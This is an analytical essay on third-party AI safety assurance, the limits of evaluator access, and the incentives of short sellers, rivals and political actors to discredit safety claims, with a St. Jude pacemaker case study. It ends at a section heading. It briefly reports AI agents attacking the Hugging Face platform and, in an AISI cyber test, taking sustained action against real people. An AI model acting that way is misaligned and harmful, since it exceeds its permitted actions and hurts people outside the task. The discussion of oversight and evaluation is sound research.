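# Who profits when AI safety verification loses trust, and how well third-party assurance withstands them

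## How AI safety claims are checked, and who gains if the checks are disbelieved

In third-party AI assurance, someone other than an AI developer checks the developer's claims about the safety of its systems. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models themselves. They publish the results in risk reports and in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their behaviour and risks. Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work because the training records, internal logs and unreleased models are confidential. They can either take the company's word or rely on a body that has seen more of this material.

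A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system or practice meets some standard of safety. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, tends to do or refuses to do, such as whether it can write working exploit code or whether it deceives its users. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Third-party assurance covers evaluations and audits done by a body other than the developer so that others can rely on the results. These relying parties are the regulators, investors, insurers, customers and members of the public who act on the claim. Usage in the field is looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any measurement of a model or the company behind it as evaluation, and keeps the word "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true.

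Once people act on such checks, money and votes can depend on whether they believe them. A discrediting campaign is an organised effort to make those who rely on safety checks stop believing a safety claim, an evaluator, or verification as a whole. Its central accusation may be true or false.

### One claim, from the developer to the public

In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued a risk report. In one section, the company argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model.

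Anthropic gave the section and some non-public material to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR could also draw on material it had seen in an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that earlier material included five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

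METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's report supported that conclusion. The survey sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, namely its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and published its original review beside an updated one.

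Somebody who wanted to damage Anthropic could have quoted the first half of that review, accurately, and left out the second.

METR was checking Anthropic's reasoning here, which is one of three jobs an outsider may do. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes all three in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means reviewing the developer's own tests and arguments, and sometimes rerunning the tests. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses different methods, such as trying to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise the developer lacks, which has less to do with judging the developer's claims.

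The timing of external evaluation also matters. Until recently, external evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the year's best-known incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company before anyone outside can test it, and much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which model tests don't assess.

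The developer also has a say in what the public reads. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

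Relying parties then act on the results of these checks. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, describes large customers who may want an audit before buying, insurers who may require one before writing a policy, and investors who want to know what risks they are taking on. Regulators read the same documents, some of which developers must now produce under reporting laws. Few of these parties can test a frontier model themselves, so doubt about the checker affects them all.

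### The evaluators in late 2026

METR has worked with the widest range of companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. Since October, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research focuses on whether models covertly work against their developers. Six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

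METR and Apollo are becoming embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access this way, and also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four partners: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

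OpenAI's assessors have less access than the company promised. A researcher interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms: six weeks, no payment, OpenAI's approval of participating staff, and no publication of results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

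Two governments run their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. That weakness became visible in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models.

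The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

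There is much less evidence for checking safety claims outside the leading companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an expert panel, gave four of nine developers (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) an F for risk assessment, a category that includes external testing.

### Four levels of assurance

A check by an outside body can range from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these checks.

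| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, reasoning traces, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | No glaring problem in that system, if the company's own statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across departments | Internal tests ran as described, and practice roughly matches policy |
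| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Full access to all models, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | A current picture of the whole company, which lapses when something material changes |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits, several independent teams | No significant deception by the company; strong enough for a treaty |

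The assurance levels range from catching mistakes to ruling out lies. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment, an undisclosed training run, or a gap between the documents and what staff do. So if a short seller or a former employee alleges that a developer hid a bad result, an AAL-1 audit cannot disprove the allegation, however competent the auditor was.

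A second weakness at the lower levels is drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part, which the paper calls abstraction error. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere in the company. The company may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the system in use is no longer the one the auditor saw. In such cases, the audit and an accusation against the company can both be correct.

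In January 2026 the paper judged that the best audits had reached AAL-1, and it listed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first to do so. Most evaluators at the time had no more access than an ordinary user. Since then, METR's spring pilot has looked at companies as well as single models, and Apollo's four months inside OpenAI match the length of an AAL-2 audit. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews across the company, and OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo may speak to in any depth. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

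The deepest engagements of late 2026 are therefore between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and routine testing before release is at AAL-1 or below. No engagement is close to AAL-3, because no evaluator has the authority to examine whatever it likes.

### Three targets

A campaign against the claim itself disputes that the system is as safe as the developer says. Evidence can often settle this, at least in principle, because someone can run the test again or find a miscounted survey answer. A claim can be true even if the evidence for it is poor. In the Opus 4.6 case, the evidence was poor, but the claim was true as far as METR could tell.

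A campaign against an evaluator tries to show that the evaluator is biased, incompetent or careless. Gyges (2026), for example, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent. Such accusations can be true. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls. The incident is grounds for criticizing how AISI ran the test, but it does not show that AISI's findings about other models were wrong, although a hostile account could easily present it that way. Redaction makes evaluators a more attractive target because, when most of the evidence is secret, readers have little besides the evaluator's reputation to rely on.

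The broadest kind of campaign would attack verification as a whole, claiming that outside checks of AI companies reveal nothing. It could cite real facts. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the American government's testing rules were still secret in September, a month after officials had settled them. These limits don't make the checks worthless, since METR's review found a counting error in a risk report and a gap in the report's argument.

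### Who gains

| Who | Form of the gain | Likeliest target |
|---|---|---|
| Short sellers | Profit from a falling share price | The claim |
| Insiders with bets | A payout from knowing a result before it is public | The claim |
| Rival developers | Customers and contracts that leave the accused company | The claim, or verification as a whole |
| Rival assurance firms | Audit work that the discredited evaluator loses | The evaluator |
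| Political campaigns | Votes, donations, and support for or against regulation | Any of the three |
| States | Less trust in another country's AI or institutions; an excuse to avoid an agreement that needs verification | Verification as a whole |
| Litigants | Damages, a settlement or a court order | The claim |
| Developers facing a critical finding | The finding carries less weight with customers and regulators | The evaluator |

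A trader takes a short position by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to profit by buying them back for less after the price falls. An activist short seller does this and then publishes accusations against the company. An insider may also trade shares, or use a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Listing a company's shares also increases the number of people who might sue it. Kahn reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and that a listed AI company that had not employed auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if a later failure sank its share price.

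Rival developers can also gain from distrust of audits, though less obviously. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to win business, particularly from governments and regulated industries. If buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless developer can make the same safety claims while spending less on safety work. It therefore gains when buyers stop believing audits, even if it proves nothing against a particular competitor, because they then have no better reason to trust a competitor's claims than its own.

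However, a rival that starts a panic may well be harmed by it too, because lost trust can spread from the accused to others who did nothing wrong. The paper's examples of this contagion are the 2008 milk scandal in China, which left lasting distrust across companies, and the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the whole nuclear industry.

A developer that wants a critical evaluator disbelieved can stop cooperating with it, which is quieter than a public campaign. METR let each company in its spring pilot withdraw silently, and acknowledges that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. A company with that much leverage has little need to campaign against an evaluator publicly before it publishes its findings.

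### Why a motive to profit does not make an accusation false

An accuser who stands to make money may still be right. The accuser profits when relying parties lose confidence, whether the fault is real or invented. Often someone notices that a company's figures do not add up and bets against it for that reason. Short sellers had bet against Enron and Wirecard before either collapsed, while the companies' auditors failed to stop enormous frauds.

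The point can be put in terms of odds. Learning that an accuser has a stake should multiply the odds that the accusation is true by

P(stake | true accusation) ÷ P(stake | false accusation).

If true and false accusations are equally likely to come from people with a stake, learning that an accuser has one doesn't change the chance that the accusation is true. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all accusations are true, and that 40 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones come from people with a stake. Learning of the stake then lowers the chance that the accusation is true from 50 to 40 per cent. That drop justifies checking the evidence more closely, but it is a poor reason to ignore it. If the two percentages were swapped, learning of the stake would raise the chance to 60 per cent.

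Critics of AI assurance have interests too. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI audits, and Kahn lists among its funders an insurance company that writes standards for auditors to check. The paper's finding that present checks are weak suits both Brundage and the insurer. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers under scrutiny, had already conceded that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that technical standards were missing. Because the two sides have opposed interests but report the same problem, neither side's motive does much to explain the finding.

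The developer's own motives need the same scrutiny. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and METR could point out the omission only because it had read the private version.

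## When discrediting a safety claim pays

A trader who shorts an AI company's shares and then attacks its safety record makes money only if the price falls far enough, and soon enough, to cover the cost and legal risk of the attack. The expected gain is

S × d × q − c − p × F

where S is the size of the position, d is the fraction by which the share price falls if relying parties believe the accusation, and q is the chance that they believe it before the trader closes the position. The cost of research, publicity and borrowed shares is c. The last term is the chance of punishment, p, times the penalty, F.

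Suppose, for illustration, that a trader shorts $50 million of shares in a listed AI developer and publishes a claim that the company hid a failed safety test. If people believe the claim, the price will drop 5 per cent, and there is an even chance that they will. The attack costs $300,000 and carries a 2 per cent risk of a $10 million penalty. The expected gain is then

$50m × 0.05 × 0.5 − $0.3m − 0.02 × $10m = $0.75m

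Changing only q and p gives these gains, in millions of dollars:

| | p = 0% | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| q = 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Raising p by one percentage point costs the trader $100,000, while lowering q by one point costs only $25,000. But p starts at just 2 per cent, and enforcers would have to raise it almost fivefold, to 9.5 per cent, before the trade stopped being profitable. Cutting q from 50 to 20 per cent would have the same effect. Halving q costs the trader $625,000, whereas doubling p costs $200,000. At these values, it is therefore better to focus on reducing q, unless the penalty, F, is much larger. If F were $50 million, even a 2 per cent risk would make the trade a small loss.

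The closest real case is that of Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, whom a Los Angeles jury convicted of securities fraud in June 2026. According to the US Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, Left took positions in companies, commented on them publicly, and closed the positions soon after. He entered the closing orders in advance and bought cheap options that expired within five days of publication, some on the same day. For a trade like that, q covers a few days at most. A company that disproves the accusation two weeks later may recover its share price without costing the accuser anything.

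Punishment came much more slowly. The profits date from 2018 to 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Short Seller Andrew Left Loses Landmark Trial* (2026), so up to eight years passed between a trade and the verdict. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a $10 million penalty eight years away is worth less than $5 million to a trader today. But Left faced up to 25 years in prison, and most people would put F far above $10 million if it included that.

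The formula has no term for whether the accusation is true. Truth affects the gain indirectly, because good evidence should raise q and lower p, but it costs money to find. If proper research costs $1 million, raises q to 0.8 and cuts p to 0.5 per cent, the expected gain is $0.95 million, against $0.75 million for the cheaper attack. Honest work earns a little more on these made-up figures, but the difference is too small for anyone to tell from an accuser's profits whether the work was honest.

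The law doesn't cleanly separate true accusations from false ones either. The law firm Fenwick notes that the case against Left did not rest on the reports being untrue, and that some of the companies Left attacked later came under regulators' scrutiny for fraud. It calls the verdict the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on the trading rather than on whether the reports were true. Left had told readers that Citron might trade at any time, but prosecutors said Left already knew the trades were coming and should have said so. *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (Institutional Investor, 2026) reports that the short-selling firm Muddy Waters now warns that on publication it will begin closing most of its position, "possibly all". Such a warning lowers p but may not lower q much, since readers who see it still have to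 decide whether the accusation is right.

### How far an accusation should move trust

Both d and q depend on how relying parties react to an accusation. They should update by Bayes' rule, using the same odds calculation that applied to an accuser's stake. Here the ratio is the probability of the accusation if the claim is sound, divided by its probability if the claim is unsound.

An insurer might be 90 per cent confident that a developer's safety claim is sound, and hear from an accuser who would speak up 80 per cent of the time if it were unsound and 20 per cent of the time if it were sound. The insurer's odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the claim. The accusation is four times as likely if the claim is unsound, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent confidence. Despite this large drop, the insurer should still think the claim is probably sound.

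If the accuser would have spoken either way, the ratio is one and the accusation alone should leave confidence at 90 per cent. Any test result or internal document that comes with it is separate evidence, and the insurer should judge it on its merits even if the accuser attacks every AI company on the market.

Often the insurer won't know whether the accuser is the discriminating kind or the kind who always accuses. If the two are equally likely, the accusation had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is unsound and a 60 per cent chance if it is sound, so the insurer's confidence in the claim should fall only to about 86 per cent.

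If the discriminating accuser had examined the company and said nothing, the insurer's confidence should have risen from 90 to about 97 per cent. Developers with sound claims can therefore benefit from selective critics, though the silence of critics who hardly ever look does not help them.

A second discriminating accuser who independently reached the same conclusion would lower confidence from 69 to 36 per cent, but one who only repeated the first accusation should not change it. A campaign that makes one source look like several can therefore greatly reduce confidence with very little evidence.

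These probabilities also give a rough idea of d. If investors expect a company to lose a quarter of its value if its safety claim proves unsound, a fall in their confidence from 90 to 69 per cent justifies a price fall of about 5 per cent. The trader in the first example only needs investors to treat the accusation as the kind that usually has some basis, even if it convinces none of them.

### Informed speakers who sometimes mislead

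An accuser's likelihood of attacking a sound claim depends on what the accuser gains by it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies a speaker who has private information about an asset, can make public announcements about it, and can trade on the price movements that follow.

*Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) builds on their model and explains how such a speaker can profit twice. A trader learns that good news is coming, sells the asset short, and announces bad news. The price drops, and the trader closes the short position at a profit. The trader then buys the asset at the low price and sells it at a higher one once the good news comes out.

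If everyone knew that the speaker was an opportunist who would speak only once, they would ignore the announcement. So the model works only if there is a real chance that the speaker is honest by nature, which lets an opportunist pass for an honest speaker, or if the speaker makes announcements repeatedly and has a reputation to build.

Benabou and Laroque's main addition was noise. Their speaker's private information is usually right but sometimes wrong, so even honest speakers make mistakes, and a wrong announcement does not prove dishonesty. Suppose an honest speaker is right 80 per cent of the time. An opportunist who has equally good information but reverses it one time in four is right 65 per cent of the time. Listeners who begin 80 per cent sure that the speaker is honest should drop to about 70 per cent after one wrong announcement, and three correct ones then bring them back to 81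 per cent. If the speaker's information were perfect, a single false announcement would expose the opportunist for good. Benabou and Laroque conclude that noise lets opportunists manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. They suggest that insiders' trading may need to be restricted where outsiders can't easily check whether a statement is truthful.

Much of this fits AI safety claims. Evaluation results are noisy, and a critic who misreads one may have made an honest mistake. Companies redact so much that few outsiders can check who is right. But the model assumes that the asset's true value comes out after each round, so the public can check each source's record. With AI, it may stay unclear for years whether a system was as safe as its developer said, and an accuser's reputation is hardly tested in the meantime. I expect opportunists to do better under those conditions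 than the model implies.

Self-interest doesn't always push a speaker towards lying. A researcher at HEC Paris models a small investor who knows what a share is worth but cannot wait years for the price to catch up. Sharing the truth makes the price move sooner, so listeners have good reason to believe the investor. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models a speaker who spreads honest, informative but vague tips. Followers sometimes push the price too far, and the speaker, who can tell when they have, trades again in the other direction. A short seller with a true but vague accusation about an AI company could profit in the same way, first as the share price falls and again as it recovers.

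Klumpp shows that having many traders with independent information also helps, because each can then do best by truthfully reporting which way their information points. No single report moves the price much, and together the reports bring it close to the true value, so a trader gains most by betting on the truth and then adding to the evidence for it. But traders still have a reason to exaggerate their certainty. For AI, this suggests giving more weight to the direction of several independent criticisms than to the confidence of any one critic. This approach also requires far more well-informed outsiders than the handful who now have deep access to the leading companies.

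### Short selling that damages the company

In Benabou and Laroque's model, the speaker changes what people believe about an asset but not what it is worth. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, examine a trader who publishes nothing but whose selling makes the company itself worth less. This happens because managers look at the share price for information about their own business.

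The company in the model is considering a project that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. With probability α, a speculator knows which it will be. The speculator can trade in two rounds, alongside other people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total orders and sets the price at the company's expected value. The manager sees the same totals, then decides whether to invest.

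An uninformed speculator can profit from short selling when a company's manager relies on the market to judge a project. The speculator sells short in the first round of trading, then sells again. The manager cannot tell this from selling by someone who knows that the project is bad, and so cancels the project. The company loses a project that was worth having on average, and the speculator buys the shares back for less. If the manager already knew how the project would turn out, the speculator would stay out of the first round, because selling would push the price below what the shares were worth.

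For this to work, the manager must have good reason to cancel after heavy selling. The condition is

(α ÷ 2) × V⁻ + (1 − α) × V̄ < 0

where V⁻ is the value of the project if it goes badly and V̄ is its average value. Suppose that the project would gain $1.2 billion or lose $800 million, so that it is worth $200 million on average. The condition then holds whenever α is above one third. At α = 0.5 the sum is −$100 million, and cancelling is the sensible response even though the manager knows that the seller may be bluffing. When the speculator in fact knows nothing, first-round selling cuts the project's expected value from about $67 million to about $22 million.

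Goldstein and Guembel trace the speculator's profit to two sources. The first-round price reflects the chance that trading will reveal useful information, and the speculator knows that it won't, so the shares are overpriced. The short position then gains from the damage to the company. A buyer can't profit from either source. Driving the price up can also damage the company by tricking it into a bad investment, but the buyer then owns shares in the company he damaged.

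In the model, speculators cannot profit this way if everyone knows they are uninformed. In AI, that would favour accusers who could plausibly claim to have seen confidential test results, whether or not they had.

The model applies to discrediting campaigns only by analogy, though a close one where outsiders decide a company's future. Goldstein and Guembel expect the effect to be especially strong when a company depends on outside finance, because lenders may also use the share price to judge the company. An AI developer seeking money for a data centre could lose it after an accusation, which would worsen its prospects even if the accusation was false. In the first example, if a lost deal deepened the price fall from 5 per cent to 8 per cent, the trader's expected gain would double to $1.5 million. The further fall would also make the accuser look right. A company's troubles after an accusation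 are therefore poor evidence that the accusation was true, unless they reveal something about the safety claim itself.

The paper offers two remedies. Regulators could impose a moderate cost on short selling, enough to deter uninformed speculators but not informed ones, who expect to earn more. Or the company could commit to going ahead after moderately bad signals and cancelling only after very bad ones. A large customer might similarly agree in advance to suspend a contract only if an accusation comes with evidence that an outsider can check. The drawback is that the customer will sometimes carry on after a true warning.

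### Rivals and political actors

A rival developer has no position to close. It wins customers from the accused company but may lose others to contagion, so its expected gain is

q × (profit from diverted customers − profit lost to contagion) − c − p × F

Suppose an accusation would drive away customers worth $40 million a year in profit, and half of that profit, $20 million, would be diverted to the rival. The rival already earns $300 million a year and would lose 5 per cent of it, $15 million, to contagion. With q, c, p and F as in the first example, the rival would expect to gain $2 million. If contagion took 7 per cent instead, it would expect to lose $1 million.

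How much a company gains by discrediting a rival's safety claim depends partly on how broad the accusation is. Customers who hear that one company's filter fails on a particular kind of request have a reason to switch to a competitor, but if they hear that nobody can test such filters, they have a reason not to buy from anyone. A large developer that sells on its safety record has the most to lose from the broader claim. A small competitor with few cautious customers risks much less by making it, though it may also attract fewer of the customers who leave its rivals.

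A trader may need people to believe the accusation for only an afternoon, but a rival may need them to believe it for months, because a business customer may take that long to change supplier. If the accused company can refute a false accusation before the customer signs the contract, the rival gets little from it.

For a political actor, the gain is a decision changed or delayed:

value of the preferred decision × change in its probability − c − p × F

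A group that values the defeat of an audit law at $20 million, and can raise the chance of defeat from 50 to 55 per cent, gains $1 million before costs. If it only wants delay, its gain before costs is the value of each month of delay times the expected number of months. Legislators may postpone a vote while someone investigates an accusation they think is serious, even if they don't believe it, and a refutation after the deadline comes too late. The same calculation applies to a group that wants stricter law and attacks a developer's safety claim to get it. A delay may be justified if the accusation is true and legislators would otherwise have relied on a bad audit.

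### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a trader whose accusation fails loses only the costs and the expected penalty. In practice the price may rise, which leaves a short seller with a loss. In the first example, if the price would rise by 3 per cent when investors disbelieve the accusation, this adds an expected loss of $0.75 million, which cancels the whole gain. Options can cap the loss, but they expire worthless if the price does not fall in time.

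The formula also doesn't explain accusers who don't profit. For an employee with no trading position who reports a real safety failure, S is zero and the formula gives a loss. People report such failures anyway, out of conscience or loyalty to colleagues, and a relying party who assumed that every accuser was calculating profit like a trader would misjudge them.

The most important omission is reputation. Suppose that a well-known short seller expects to earn $5 million from future reports, and would lose all of it if the public discovered that one accusation was false. A 30 per cent chance of discovery is an expected cost of $1.5 million, twice the expected gain in the first example. This short seller would therefore expect to lose money on a false report, even if it never led to a court case. A true report may make the next one more valuable.

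*Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models analysts of differing competence who choose when to predict an event. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a late one hurts it more, while the reputation of an analyst who stays silent slowly improves. Earlier predictions are also more credible. Even an honest expert who cares about being thought competent may therefore keep quiet about a real weakness in a safety claim, and the payoff formula would not capture this.

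*Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* (Gelsomini) models traders who can move prices by disclosing their trades or making announcements. If they put little weight on future profits, they would mislead investors whenever investors believed them, so investors ignore them and prices don't move. For accusers like these, q in the formula falls to zero. The choice of q should therefore depend on who is speaking, and an accusation without evidence should get less weight the more obviously the accuser stands to gain from a single lie. This protects relying parties only if they know who the accuser is and work out the accuser's incentives before the position closes, which for some of Left's options meant the same day.

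## Short sellers who publish safety failures

In a short-selling campaign over a safety fault, someone finds the fault, a trader takes a short position, the accusation goes public, and the trader closes the position. The finder and the trader may be different people, since specialists who understand a product often have no money to trade with and can sell what they know to a fund. The fund shorts the shares or buys put options, which gain value as the price falls. It publishes a report with a disclaimer about its position, and if the price drops, it may close that position within hours.

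Security researchers normally warn the manufacturer privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish, so that attackers don't learn of the fault before users have the fix. A short seller has good reason to skip the warning, because a company with three months' notice can announce the fault and the repair together, and its share price may hardly move.

### St. Jude Medical's heart devices

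St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, made pacemakers and implantable defibrillators that communicated by radio with a transmitter in the patient's home, called Merlin@home, which sent data to the company's network. In the spring of 2016 MedSec, a cybersecurity company, approached the short-selling firm Muddy Waters with research on the devices' security. According to Muddy Waters' founder, Carson Block, the firm hired MedSec as a consultant, paid a licence fee for the research, and promised it a percentage of any profit from shorting St. Jude's shares (Finkle, 2016, *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*). MedSec would earn more the further the shares fell, which gave it a reason to make the findings sound as alarming as possible.

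The two firms published on 25 August 2016 without telling St. Jude first. Muddy Waters acknowledged in its report that this broke with standard practice. It argued that the US Department of Homeland Security had investigated flaws in St. Jude's devices in 2014, that serious holes remained, and that the company could not be trusted to put patients before profits if someone approached it privately. Muddy Waters left the technical details of the flaws out of the report.

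*Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reports that St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day. On the Friday they traded as low as $75.34, then closed slightly up after a trading halt and a statement from the company. By Monday evening they were at $79.45, about 3 per cent below their price before the report.

The timing suited a short seller because Abbott Laboratories had agreed in April to buy St. Jude for $25 billion, or $85 a share, which made a rise far above $85 unlikely. The shares had been trading at about $82, so a trader who shorted $10 million of them would lose roughly $380,000 if Abbott completed the purchase at that price. At Friday's low, the same trader had gained about $800,000, and would have made far more if the accusation had led Abbott to abandon the purchase.

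St. Jude first called the allegations "absolutely untrue" without naming specific errors. A day later it said that most of the observations applied to older versions of Merlin@home, which lacked security updates that the company sent out automatically. A medical-device security expert at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Finkle that this sounded reasonable, but admitted not knowing how MedSec had done its tests.

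Researchers at the University of Michigan then tried to reproduce the results. MedSec had offered screenshots of error messages as proof of a successful attack, but the Michigan team got the same messages from a device with no security fault. Kevin Fu, who led the university's centre for medical-device security, compared MedSec's claim to blaming hackers for a computer with an unplugged keyboard. He said the report was inconclusive, but added, "We're not saying the report is false". Robert Graham, another security expert, accused Muddy Waters of giving misleading details and telling outright lies.

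St. Jude sued both firms on 7 September, accusing them of false advertising, conspiracy and market manipulation. By then its shares had fallen about 4 per cent since the report, according to MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016). Anyone judging the report at that point could see that a respected university had published a rebuttal, that St. Jude had sued, and that the accuser was openly profiting from the fall in the shares.

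On 9 January 2017, shortly after Abbott completed the purchase, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that a hacker could remotely access St. Jude's devices. It knew of no harm to patients and advised them to keep using the devices, as Fortune (2017) reported. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, credits MedSec with finding the flaw and records that St. Jude itself validated it. The transmitter and the company's network did not check each other's identity, so a skilled attacker could get between them and interfere with their communications. The flaw scored 8.9 out of 10 for severity.

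In an April 2017 warning letter, the FDA criticised St. Jude for breaking its own procedures when it evaluated the August 2016 report, by releasing a fix before it had approved the formal request for corrective action. The FDA also disclosed that St. Jude had commissioned a security analysis from an outside firm in 2014 and then failed to use its findings in its risk assessments, according to Fox Business' *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. This gives some support to Muddy Waters's excuse for not warning the company, since St. Jude had already received a private warning and had not acted on it properly.

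In August, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) described three flaws that MedSec had found in the pacemakers themselves. A skilled attacker near the patient could bypass the authentication and issue commands, or drain the battery with repeated wake-up signals. Some models also sent patient information unencrypted. Even so, the lawsuit was still running that September, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). Abbott later settled it.

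| Statement made in August 2016 | How it held up |
|---|---|
| MedSec and Muddy Waters: attackers could break into the devices | Right |
| MedSec and Muddy Waters: the screenshots prove it | Poor evidence, since an innocent cause produced the same messages |
| St. Jude: the allegations are "absolutely untrue" | Wrong |
| St. Jude: most of the observations concern old software | Wrong about the transmitter flaw, which affected every version before the one St. Jude began releasing that December |
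| University of Michigan: the evidence is inconclusive | Right about the evidence it tested |

The accusers were right about the main point, although they were careless with some of their evidence. The rebuttal was accurate, but an investor who took "inconclusive" to mean "false" would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

A true accusation also didn't justify the most drastic response, because few patients would have been safer without a pacemaker. The security flaw was a good reason to update many devices, but the firmware update could itself make a pacemaker malfunction or, in the worst case, fail completely. Abbott's medical advisers therefore recommended that doctors discuss the update with each patient, and that patients who depended on their pacemakers have it done where temporary pacing was available.

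### Real flaws in AMD's processors that hardly moved the price

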